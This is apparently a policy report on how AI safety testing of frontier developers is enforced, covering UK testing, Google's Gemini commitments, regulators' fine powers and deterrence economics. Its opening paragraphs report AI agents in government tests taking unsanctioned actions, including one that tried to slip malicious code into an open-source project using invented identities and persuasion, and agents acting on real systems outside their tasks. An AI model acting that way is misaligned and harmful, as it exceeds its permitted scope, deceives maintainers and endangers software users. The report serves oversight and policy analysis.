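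The institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and tried to persuade a maintainer to approve the code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no real-world harm from any of the runs.

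eWEEK cautions that these conditions differed greatly from ordinary commercial use, so an 8% rate of misbehaviour says little about what customers would see. The tests do show that outsiders can find dangerous behaviour when developers cooperate fully. They also show that a government tester can have trouble containing an agent, since some of the agents dealt with real people and systems outside their assigned tasks. A law that compelled developers to hand over models would need to set rules for the institute's own test environments too.

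The AI Security Institute says its budget is £66 million a year. In late November the government announced another £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. More money would let the institute run more tests, but developers could still refuse them.

### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

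Google appeared to break a voluntary promise when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. Google and other companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Like the White House accord of 2026, these commitments were not legally enforceable. Signatories promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it, to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment.

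*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, sets out the sequence of events. On 25 March Google made the model available to anyone for free, without publishing any safety results. In early April a Google manager said the company considered the release "experimental". On 9 April Fortune (2025) reported critics' view that Google had broken its promises, and the company did not answer the magazine's questions about whether the institute had tested the model. Google published a model card, a short safety report, on 16 April. The card did not mention outside testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to external testers without naming them.

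In August, 60 British parliamentarians called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, said it was keeping its commitments. It told TIME that its models undergo rigorous safety checks by the institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". But Google told the magazine that it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release.

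Google has a reasonable defence on the first promise. It said in April that it had tested the model internally before release, and the words "as appropriate" left it to decide whether to wait for outside testers. PauseAI claims only that Google violated the spirit of this promise. The second accusation is stronger, because Google took five months to confirm the institute's involvement, even though a journalist had asked about it. The commitment set no deadline for an explanation, but an explanation that late is of little use to anyone deciding whether to trust a new model.

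The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the outside testers and the dates of their tests. A statute would normally settle these points in its definitions, so that a company could not avoid a duty by calling a public release experimental.

Google received some bad publicity but no other known penalty. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the company had complied, the minister Feryal Clark replied that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She did not say whether Google had done so, and she welcomed its latest safety framework. If Google released a model in the same way today, California's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for the missing transparency report. Google might argue that an experimental release was mainly for evaluation,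 but that would be hard to argue for a model that anyone could use.

### Large fines for other breaches

British regulators can impose larger fines than the EU's AI Act allows, though for different conduct. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it. Three of them have powers over large technology companies:

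| Regulator | Maximum fine | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Illegal content and harm to children on online services |
| Information Commissioner, under data protection law | £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Misuse of personal data |
| Competition and Markets Authority | 10% of worldwide turnover | Anti-competitive conduct and unfair treatment of consumers |

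For a developer with worldwide revenue of £10 billion, a 10% fine would be £1 billion, compared with £300 million under the AI Act's 3% cap. But none of the three could normally fine a developer for skipping a biological-weapons evaluation. Ofcom supervises online services that people in the UK can use, including some chatbots, so its powers do not cover a model that is still inside the laboratory. The competition authority might act if a company misled consumers about its safety testing, but not if the company said nothing about it.

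The Information Commissioner comes closest to having a power to compel testing, because developers often train models on personal data and must assess the privacy risks of doing so. In October 2023 the commissioner's office issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, the company behind Snapchat, after provisionally finding that it had not properly assessed the risks of its chatbot, My AI, before launch. Snap carried out a fuller assessment, and the office closed the case in 2024 without a fine. A British regulator can therefore press a company to assess an AI product, but the assessment required by law covers only people's data rights, not what a criminal could do with the model.

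### The promised AI bill

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. It won the election that July but has not introduced a bill to do this. In October 2025 a witness told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that the government was rumoured to have delayed its consultation until the new year. According to the UK Parliament transcript, the witness was also concerned that the bill would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's" and leave out recent systems such as ChatGPT.

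Pressure for legislation grew in 2026. In June the House of Lords debated the case for an AI law covering every sector, at the request of the Conservative peer Lord Holmes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In July Narayan defended voluntary testing but did not rule out legislation. The government's AI policy update on 7 September contained no frontier AI bill. A week later the Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded an inquiry by calling for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The inquiry covered both the development and the use of AI (UK Parliament, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*).

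Narayan promised on 12 October to "legislate wherever necessary", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, replied that his announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

A week later ministers proposed an AI clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns essential services such as energy, water and health. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the aim is to understand how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, and that details will follow in secondary legislation.

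Commentators disagree about how far the clause would go. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, argues that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise them if they refused. On her reading, a developer could become a "critical supplier" because an energy company used its model. Jack Miller, who works for the technology company HelmGuard, reads the clause much more narrowly in *Cyber security*, written after MPs debated the bill in late November. Miller says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and leaves the reporting of near misses voluntary. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

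Both accounts could be partly right, if the clause gives ministers broad powers that they intend to use sparingly. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would be a poor basis for requiring a biological-weapons test, because it belongs to a law about cyber risks to essential services. Peers have also sought more direct powers. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments that, according to Mondaq, concerned statutory powers for the institute.

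The business committee made the strongest proposal in its November report. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reports that the MPs want such a bill in the next parliamentary session, with a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, block a release, or suspend a service. These powers would apply during a model's development, which would avoid the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers a model under test.

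The government had not accepted that plan when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before senior MPs on 30 November. He read from a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said he wanted an international agreement under the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 that would let independent experts check developers' work. At home, he promised to pass the cyber bill and asked the AI companies to be transparent. He had also personally questioned the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Few regulators can apply that kind of pressure, but it depends on the companies' goodwill and the prime minister's attention.

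### Whether a legal power would help

Supporters of the voluntary system argue that developers share more with an organisation that cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warns that making the AI Security Institute a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted, independent technical body. If a bad result could lead to a fine, a developer's lawyers might review every document before the testers saw it. In the July tests, two rival companies' models ran without their usual filters, which suggests how much developers will allow when they trust the testers. The EU waited a long time for Anthropic's Mythos model, but the Commission did not yet have its legal powers, so the delay does not show that such powers damage cooperation.

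Voluntary testing can also be quick. The institute began its July tests four days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and finished them three days later. The EU's AI Office must complete several formal steps before it can use its power to test a model.

Another argument is that strict rules might lead developers to delay releases in Britain. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. This is weak evidence against a testing law, because the UK had no such law and its delays must have had other causes. Those causes may also explain much of the EU's figure.

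Critics argue that developers can withhold access when it matters most. A company has the strongest reason to avoid an outside test when its model is worrying and a rival is about to launch, and Google's late sharing of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows that developers can release a model without waiting for the institute. In 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that the voluntary approach was failing to assure the public that AI systems were safe, and called for statutory powers. Developers told the business committee that they would not release unsafe models, but the MPs found that companies use different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

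The business committee and the Tony Blair Institute, though on opposite sides, agree that the testers should not become the regulator. A separate regulator could hold a power to compel access and use it only after cooperation had failed, while the testing institute continued its informal work. Developers might still be more guarded if they expected the testing institute to pass on its findings. That risk seems worth taking, because the present system depends most on goodwill when a developer has the most to hide.

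The most serious known interruption to the institute's access came from the US government. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked testing bodies outside the US from examining frontier models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, gave a milder account, telling Parliament that the government had worked with the laboratories and the US government "to retain access" and that the institute was now testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

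A British law could not have lifted an American ban. If it had barred untested models from the UK market, a developer bound by the American ban would have withheld its model from British customers. This would have affected the government too. In two pilot programmes, officials used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments, and Narayan wants to extend that work with the most advanced models.

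## What a breach would cost a frontier developer

No authority in the EU, the United States, China or the UK has publicly fined a frontier developer for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities. Their powers, and the use they had made of them by early December 2026, are as follows:

| Regime | Enforcer | Maximum fine or penalty | Power to stop a model | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
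| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict, withdraw or recall it | Information requests, but no fines or restrictions |
| California's SB 53 | Attorney general, in court | $1 million per violation | None in the penalty clause | No public case |
| California's unfair competition and nuisance laws | Attorney general, in court | $2,500 per violation for each defendant, plus profits and abatement costs | Injunction | Lawsuit against OpenAI, no ruling |
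| New York's RAISE Act | Attorney general, in court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | None in the penalty clause | In force from January 2027 |
| US federal consumer law | Federal Trade Commission | Generally none for a first breach | None specific to AI models | Inquiry into several developers |
| China's AI, network and data laws | Cyberspace Administration and other authorities | 10 million yuan ($1.43 million) for security failures; 5% of turnover for misuse of personal data | Can suspend a service or have it removed from app stores | Thousands of AI products removed, mostly for other breaches |
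| United Kingdom | None | None | None | Not applicable |

Whether any of these sums would deter a developer depends on what it would gain from the breach. A $1 million penalty could deter a company that would save $100,000 by not filing a report, but probably not one that would earn $50 million by releasing a model early.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders compare the benefit of an offence with the punishment, multiplied by the chance of receiving it. For a company that cares only about money, a fine deters a breach only if

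p × F > g

Here g is the company's gain from the breach, including extra profit and saved costs, and F is the fine it would pay. p is the chance that an authority discovers the breach and makes the company pay, so it is usually much lower than the chance of discovery alone. If a state had a 20% chance of discovering a shortened test, sued in half of the cases it discovered and won half of its lawsuits, p would be 5%.

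A developer with $50 billion a year in revenue might cut its biological-weapons tests short to launch a model two weeks before a rival. If the head start raised its usual two-week sales of about $1.9 billion by 5%, it would bring in an extra $96 million. If half of that paid for the computing power to serve customers, the gain would be $48 million. The 5% is an assumption, but half is a realistic share for computing, since figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) put computing and infrastructure at 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

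The fine would have to exceed these amounts to deter the developer:

| Chance of paying the fine (p) | Fine that equals the gain |
|---|---|
| 100% | $48 million |
| 50% | $96 million |
| 10% | $480 million |
| 5% | $960 million |
| 1% | $4.8 billion |

A single $1 million penalty would not deter this developer even if it were certain to pay. Becker pointed out that a government can make up for a low chance of punishment by raising the fine, which costs less than hiring more investigators. A government cannot do this if the law caps fines at a low amount.

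The gain from a real launch could be much larger than $48 million, or close to nothing. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but its next model, GPT-6.2, had a lacklustre debut. That debut was a major reason OpenAI's run rate in November was nearly 20% below its internal outlook, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The shortfall is about $12 billion a year, or $460 million every two weeks. If a better model would have closed the gap, launching it two weeks early could have been worth about $230 million after computing costs. With a 10% chance of having to pay a fine, only one above $2.3 billion would outweigh that gain. But launching early may only bring forward sales the developer would have made anyway.

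Taking away the profits from a breach, as California has asked the court to do to OpenAI, lowers the fine needed for deterrence but does not remove the need for one. A developer with a 10% chance of losing its $48 million gain would still keep the gain nine times out of ten, so the state would need to add a fine of more than $432 million to deter the breach.

Delay also weakens a fine. If a developer expects to earn 10% a year on its money, paying a $400 million fine three years after a breach is equivalent to paying about $300 million at the time of the breach.

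A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell gave a different rule for setting fines in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). In their basic model, the fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment, so that the company on average pays for the harm it causes. A company that gains more from a breach than other people lose would still commit it, and the theory treats that as a good outcome.

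For a skipped test, the harm that matters is the expected harm. Suppose a full test would reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000. Skipping it causes expected harm of $10 million, so at a 10% chance of punishment the right fine is $100 million. The developer with a $48 million gain would still skip the test. If the test reduced the chance by 1 in 1,000, the expected harm would be $100 million and the right fine $1 billion, which would deter the developer. Nobody can measure such small probabilities reliably, so the formula cannot determine how large the fine should be. A legislature that has already decided the tests are worth doing can instead base the fine on the developer's gain, which is easier to estimate.

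### What the maximum fines are worth in revenue

SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which OpenAI would take in as revenue in about ten and a half minutes at a run rate of $50 billion a year. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had told investors its run rate for September was almost $50 billion. News reports in late September, citing unnamed sources, had earlier put it near $70 billion, a rate at which $1 million would take about seven and a half minutes. That figure was probably too high. A source told Reuters that it came mainly from an attempt to match the way Anthropic counts revenue, which includes sales through cloud companies such as Amazon.

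Run rates can overstate revenue because they often multiply one good month by twelve. OpenAI's actual revenue from July to September was $10 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that slower pace, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

The other American maximums are also small compared with a run rate of $50 billion a year. New York's $3 million for a later violation is 32 minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The $8 million at the top of the realistic range for the Midas Project's accusations is 84 minutes. Only California's unfair competition law could produce a much larger figure. Its maximums, as calculated earlier, range from $400,000 to $5 billion depending on how the court counts violations, or from four minutes of revenue to more than five weeks.

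The EU's 3% sounds like 11 days of revenue, but it applies to the preceding financial year, and a fast-growing developer may now earn far more than it did then. The figures below assume that the Commission decides in 2026 and that "preceding" means the year before its decision:

| Developer | Yearly revenue at a recent pace | Time to earn $1 million | EU maximum | Time to earn the EU maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
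| OpenAI | $50 billion | 10.5 minutes | About $390 million | 2.8 days |
| Anthropic | $65 billion | 8 minutes | $138 million | 18.5 hours |
| Alphabet | $403 billion | 78 seconds | $12.1 billion | 11 days |

OpenAI's maximum is an estimate based on its run rate, which rose from about $6 billion in 2024 to $20 billion at the start of 2026. Its 2025 revenue was probably around $13 billion, halfway between the two. Anthropic's maximum is more certain because the company published its accounts before selling shares to the public, and they show 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026) reports that its revenue from April to June 2026 alone was more than twice that. Alphabet's revenue is the total in its 2025 results.

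Because of the lag, the date of a decision could matter more than the seriousness of the breach. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and about $17 billion in the third quarter. If it earns another $17 billion in the fourth, its revenue for the year will be about $50 billion and the maximum EU fine will rise to $1.5 billion. A decision in January 2027 could then cost Anthropic 11 times as much as one in December 2026 for the same conduct. OpenAI's maximum fine would rise to about $1 billion if it earned $34 billion in 2026, which fits its reported quarters and run rates.

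Under Becker's condition, with the same assumptions about a two-week head start, OpenAI would gain $48 million, so the maximum fine of $390 million would deter it only if the chance of paying were above 12%. Anthropic would gain about $62 million because its run rate is higher, so its maximum fine of $138 million would deter it only if the chance were above 45%. After the new year, both thresholds would fall below 5%. But if the Commission normally imposed a tenth of the maximum, a fine decided in 2026 would be too small to deter either company, even if each were certain to pay.

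Accounting choices also affect a fine cap based on turnover. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales came through distributors such as Amazon and Google, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). If Anthropic left these sales out, its turnover for that year would fall to about $2.4 billion and its maximum fine to $73 million. The Commission would have to decide how to compare two developers that record the same kind of sale differently.

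Alphabet, Google's parent company, could face a fine of up to $12.1 billion, about 88 times Anthropic's 2026 maximum, if the whole group's revenue counts. Most of that revenue comes from advertising and other older businesses, so the fine would be very large compared with anything Google could gain by releasing one Gemini model early. If the gain were $48 million, a 0.4% chance of the fine would be enough to deter it. The EU's cap is therefore a greater threat to established technology groups than to a laboratory whose revenue has only recently started growing quickly.

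### What compliance costs

OpenAI has given a rare figure for the cost of checking its own models. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began analysing about 50 petabytes of data to review what its agents had done during training and evaluation. Infobae reports that the review used about 7,000 graphics processors at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, and could last for months because OpenAI had to reconstruct the activity month by month.

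A $1 million penalty would pay for two days of that work at $500,000 a day. A 90-day review would cost at least $45 million, so if a developer had a 10% chance of being fined for skipping one, the fine would have to exceed $450 million for the expected penalty to be larger than the cost of the review. The true cost is probably higher, because $500,000 a day is about $3 an hour for each processor, which is a plausible price for the computing alone and leaves little for the staff who read the results.

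The review is not typical of pre-release testing, because OpenAI was looking back over many months of activity and had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by the end of September. Even so, its daily cost is less than 0.4% of OpenAI's daily revenue. For a successful developer, the delay from thorough testing costs more than the testing itself. Two weeks of work at this rate would cost $7 million, whereas the developer in the earlier example gained $48 million by launching two weeks sooner.

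In the United States, SB 53 and the RAISE Act can make developers publish documents, but their penalty caps are too low to make developers delay a valuable launch. Suppose a safety framework takes $500,000 of staff time to write, and a developer without one has a 90% chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is $900,000, so writing the framework costs less.

Private lawsuits can cost a developer much more than a regulator's fine. In 2025 Anthropic recorded a $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had copied, equal to about a third of its revenue that year and 11 times the most the EU could fine it in 2026. OpenAI faced lawsuits from at least eight states over harm to ChatGPT's users before California sued it, according to the Associated Press. But private claimants have little to sue over if a skipped test harms nobody, so these lawsuits put pressure on a developer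 mainly when it expects that skipping a test will lead to harm.

### A month without the EU or China

An order that kept a developer out of the EU would probably cost it more than the largest fine. Anthropic earned about a third of its 2025 revenue outside the United States. If that share still holds, an annual run rate of $65 billion implies sales of about $1.8 billion a month outside the country. EU sales are lower, because that figure includes customers in the UK, Japan, India and elsewhere. If the EU accounted for a third of it, a month's exclusion would cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue, more than four times the largest fine the EU could impose on it in 2026.

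OpenAI has not published a comparable breakdown. If its sales were split the same way, it would lose about $460 million a month in the EU.

Lost revenue normally exceeds lost profit because a company saves the cost of serving the customers it loses. Anthropic might not save much. Its contracts for computing power and other infrastructure could total $807 billion, according to Muppidi and Hirsch (2026), in *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*. Some of these contracts can't be cancelled, so the company must pay for the capacity even if it doesn't use it. It could reduce the loss by using the idle capacity for American customers, since it lists a shortage of computing power among its main risks.

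The damage could also outlast the order. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave at any time because they have no long-term contract. Less than 20% of its 2025 revenue came from subscriptions, and much of the rest would end as soon as customers stopped using the models. A European bank that moved its software to a rival's model for a month might stay there.

A narrower order would cost much less. The Commission could restrict a developer's newest model and leave its older ones on sale, so the developer would lose only what customers would have paid for the improvement. If the new model raised European sales by 5%, a month's restriction would cost Anthropic $30 million rather than $600 million. That is less than the gain from many early launches, but the order would at least remove the European part of that gain.

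Exclusion from China would cost OpenAI and Anthropic almost nothing because neither offers its models there, but it could threaten a Chinese developer's whole business. A developer that earned 10 billion yuan a year, all of it in China, would lose about 830 million yuan ($119 million) if it were suspended for a month. The highest fine in the Cybersecurity Law, 10 million yuan, is less than that developer would earn in nine hours.

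Didi's experience gives a rough check on such estimates. Its revenue in 2022 was an average of 2.75 billion yuan a month lower than the year before, partly because of lockdowns. Each month's shortfall was about a third of its record fine. Didi kept its existing users throughout, so a full suspension might have cost it far more each month.

### Whether regulators would use the threat

A threat to close a market deters a developer only if the developer believes it. China's authorities can make the threat believable more easily, because they have carried it out before and can do without almost any single service. Users of a suspended chatbot could choose from hundreds of other registered services.

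The Commission's threat to ban a model from the EU market is less credible, because European companies have built products on American models and a sudden withdrawal would hurt them as well as the developer. An EU official has admitted that this dependence might make the EU hesitate. President Trump has also threatened to retaliate against European fines on American companies, and a ban would probably anger him more than a fine.

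However, Europe's dependence on American AI is spread across several developers. If the Commission withdrew an OpenAI model, customers could switch to Anthropic, Google or the French company Mistral, at some cost and inconvenience. The threat of withdrawal would be much weaker if several leading developers broke the same rule, because withdrawing all their models at once would leave few good substitutes.

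The Commission's threat to delay or withdraw a model is most believable in the days around its launch, provided that the Commission can show the urgency and risk of serious damage that its interim powers require. A model that is about to launch has no customers yet, so delaying it does little harm to European businesses, while the developer loses the head start it hoped to gain. Withdrawing the model once thousands of companies rely on it does them far more harm.

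Italy's privacy regulator set a European precedent for a short exclusion in 2023, when it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. ChatGPT was unavailable in the country for about four weeks, until the company made changes. ChatGPT was only a few months old then and few businesses relied on it, so a regulator would find the same step harder today.

### Disasters larger than the company

Steven Shavell described a further limit on fines and damages in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Because it can lose no more than it owns, it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. It will spend too little on preventing the worst disasters, even if courts always find it liable.

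Anthropic had total assets of about $147 billion at the end of June 2026, most of it in cash and short-term investments. If a $500 million programme of tests and safeguards reduced the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, twice its cost. But a company with $147 billion to lose would save only $147 million on average, so it would not spend the $500 million if it considered only its own liability.

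Anthropic has since raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Even if it had spent none of this money, its expected saving would rise only to $228 million.

The richest developers could pay for smaller disasters. SB 53 defines $1 billion of property damage as catastrophic, and Anthropic's cash and investments in June were more than 130 times that amount. OpenAI says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. A new laboratory with $50 million would be judgment-proof after almost any serious incident, though it might also have less computing power to build a dangerous model.

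When punishment is unlikely, it takes less harm to reach the limit. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, if a developer had only a 10% chance of paying for a disaster, the right fine for $20 billion of harm would be $200 billion, more than all of Anthropic's assets in June. Investigators would presumably notice the disaster but might be unable to prove which company's model an attacker had used.

Investors value the leading developers at far more than their assets. OpenAI's latest funding round valued it at $1.25 trillion, and its shareholders could lose all of that. A developer therefore arguably has over a trillion dollars at stake, not $130 billion, and owners who expect a disaster to wipe out their shares have a strong reason to prevent one. The valuation is less help to victims, because it depends on future profits that a disaster could destroy within days. Suppliers owed hundreds of billions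 of dollars for computing power would also compete for whatever remained. In an American liquidation, regulators' fines generally rank behind ordinary debts.

Money also cannot compensate people who have died. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that these could expose it to product liability, but the worst of these outcomes might leave no one alive to bring a claim.

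### Insurance, personal liability and control in advance

Governments could require developers to carry insurance against disasters they couldn't pay for themselves. If an insurer put the chance of a $100 billion disaster at 1 in 1,000 a year, it would charge at least $100 million a year. If good testing halved that chance, the developer could save $50 million a year, even if no disaster or investigation ever happened. The insurer would also have a reason to check the tests.

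Pricing this insurance is difficult because insurers rely on past losses, and no AI disaster of this size has happened. An insurer that can't tell good testing from bad will charge careful and careless developers the same, and insured developers may then take less care. Insurers can also run out of money. American law makes nuclear power companies buy insurance and contribute to a shared pool, but it limits their total liability, so the public still bears the risk of the largest accidents.

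Another reply is **personal liability** for the people who make the decisions. A prison sentence or a ban from senior posts does not depend on the company's assets. Personal liability may be especially relevant where founders control a developer, because outside shareholders who lose money from a fine cannot easily replace them. Anthropic's chief executive and his six co-founders were set to hold 50.1% of the votes after the company's public listing.

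Most of the laws in the table penalise only companies, and China's fines on managers are small. California's complaint includes placeholders for 100 unnamed defendants, according to IBTimes UK, but these are routine in the state and do not show that the attorney general plans to sue any executive. Personal fines would also achieve little if the company could reimburse the person fined, so a law would have to forbid that.

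Harsh personal penalties could discourage testing. An executive who could go to prison for releasing a model known to be dangerous might prefer not to find out whether it is. To prevent this, the law would need to punish the decision not to test at least as severely. Prosecutors would then have to prove who made that decision, which is hard in a company where dozens of people approve a launch.

Regulating safety in advance avoids the need to make a company pay for a disaster. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that safety rules work better than liability when a company could not pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit, and that liability works better when the company understands the risks and precautions better than the regulator does. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, because the damage from its worst disasters could exceed any developer's assets,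 and developers know far more about their models than officials do.

A testing duty lets a regulator punish a developer for a missing test before anyone is hurt. The fine only has to outweigh the gain from skipping the test, not the cost of the disaster that the test might have prevented. In the earlier example, that meant a fine of $480 million if the developer had a 10% chance of paying it, which OpenAI and Anthropic could both afford. The judgment-proof problem is therefore a reason to punish missing tests rather than wait for disasters, but it does not justify a maximum fine as low as $1 million.

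A government could go further and forbid a release until the developer had shown that its tests were adequate. The developer could no longer gain two weeks by skipping them, so deterrence would not depend on discovering the breach later. But if a regulator wrongly held back a safe model for a month, the developer in the example could lose about $100 million in profit, and customers would have to wait for a useful product. Requiring approval would also do little good if officials could not judge whether the tests were adequate.

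Approval at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face either, because one of the models involved was still in development. To prevent such an attack, a regulator would have to check the test environment before the developer switched the agents on.

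## Whether penalties change what developers do

No researcher has measured how a fine changes an AI developer's testing, because by early December 2026 no authority had publicly imposed one. The closest evidence comes from industries with a long record of fines and from what AI developers did in 2025 and 2026 as the new laws took effect.

### Fines, inspections and combinations of the two

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of how governments deter corporate crime. Punitive sanctions such as fines had no significant deterrent effect when governments used them alone. Regulatory policy, a category that includes inspections, did deter companies, though not in every type of study. Only combinations of measures consistently deterred both companies and individual managers.

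An earlier review by the same team, *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), shows how small these effects are. It expresses many of them as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 would mean perfect deterrence. Ten studies of penalties on companies averaged 0.083, which could be due to chance. Six studies of combined measures averaged 0.114, which is statistically significant but would explain only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies. The results for regulatory policy conflict. Eight studies that compared groups of companies found a large deterrent effect, while eighteen that used correlations found slightly more offending under stricter regulation, though that could also be due to chance.

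Such studies may understate what fines achieve, because the companies that break the law most often also tend to receive the most fines. A simple comparison can therefore make fines look useless or even harmful. Studies that follow companies over time are better at separating cause from effect, but the earlier review found only two it could use on company penalties, and neither showed clear deterrence. Other flaws exaggerate deterrence, since the least rigorous studies tended to find the strongest effects. In an evidence map, the International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, a research organisation, rates confidence in the review by Simpson and colleagues as high and in the later one by Schell-Busey and colleagues as low.

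The criminologist John Braithwaite still considered the later review's conclusions credible. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) stresses inspections because they make detection more likely. That fits Becker's condition for deterrence, under which even a large fine has little effect if the company will probably never pay it. Braithwaite also pointed out that policymakers want fewer deaths and injuries, not compliance for its own sake. A developer could likewise run every test the law requires and still release a dangerous model.

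Of the laws on AI testing, the EU's comes closest to the combinations that worked, while California's SB 53 has a penalty but no inspections. However, nearly half of the earlier review's estimates concern environmental offences, where an inspector can often measure the pollution, which is much easier than judging whether a biological-weapons evaluation was good enough.

### Companies that fix prices again

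Price-fixing cartels are a closer comparison, because they involve large, well-advised companies that hide their breaches and can face fines of hundreds of millions of dollars. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), the economist John Connor identified hundreds of companies that had joined more than one international cartel since 1990. In *Recidivism Eliminated* (2011), the US Justice Department officials Gregory Werden, Scott Hammond and Belinda Barnett found no reoffending by anyone convicted of a cartel offence in the United States since 1999.

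Both findings can be true. Connor counted companies that had belonged to several cartels, even if the cartels overlapped in time, while the officials counted only new offences after an American conviction. A company that joined five cartels before anyone caught it would be a repeat offender on Connor's count but not on theirs. The officials' count also misses any reoffending that remains secret.

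Even if American enforcement did stop reoffending, fines may not have been the cause. The United States also imprisons executives who fix prices, and it does not prosecute the first cartel member to confess. SB 53 and Article 101 of the EU AI Act contain neither measure. Simpson and colleagues did find some evidence that fines matter. When they looked only at penalties for companies' financial offences, which include cartels, they found a significant deterrent effect, though few studies measured it.

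### What Europe's privacy fines achieved

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), technology companies have faced fines based on turnover since May 2018. Regulators had imposed €7.1 billion in fines by January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey January 2026* (2026). Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, accounted for €4.04 billion of that.

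The largest of these fines did not end the conduct it punished. In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion, about 1% of the company's revenue for the previous year, for sending Europeans' data to the United States. It also ordered Meta to suspend the transfers, but a new EU-US data agreement gave the transfers a legal basis before the deadline for suspending them.

*Narrowing Data Protection's Enforcement Gap* (Lancieri, 2022) reviewed 26 studies of the GDPR and California's privacy law and found that none showed a meaningful improvement in people's privacy. Lancieri blames in particular the fact that companies know far more than regulators and customers about how they use data, and that many have enough market power to leave unhappy customers with few alternatives. Regulators of frontier AI face a similar gap in knowledge.

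*Tracking on the Web, Mobile and the Internet-of-Things* (2022), a survey of research, cites a finding that websites' connections to outside companies fell by about 40% after the GDPR came into force. It is hard to attribute the fall to fines, because the largest ones came years later, though companies may have reacted to the threat of them. Other research found that websites cut their use of outside vendors only briefly.

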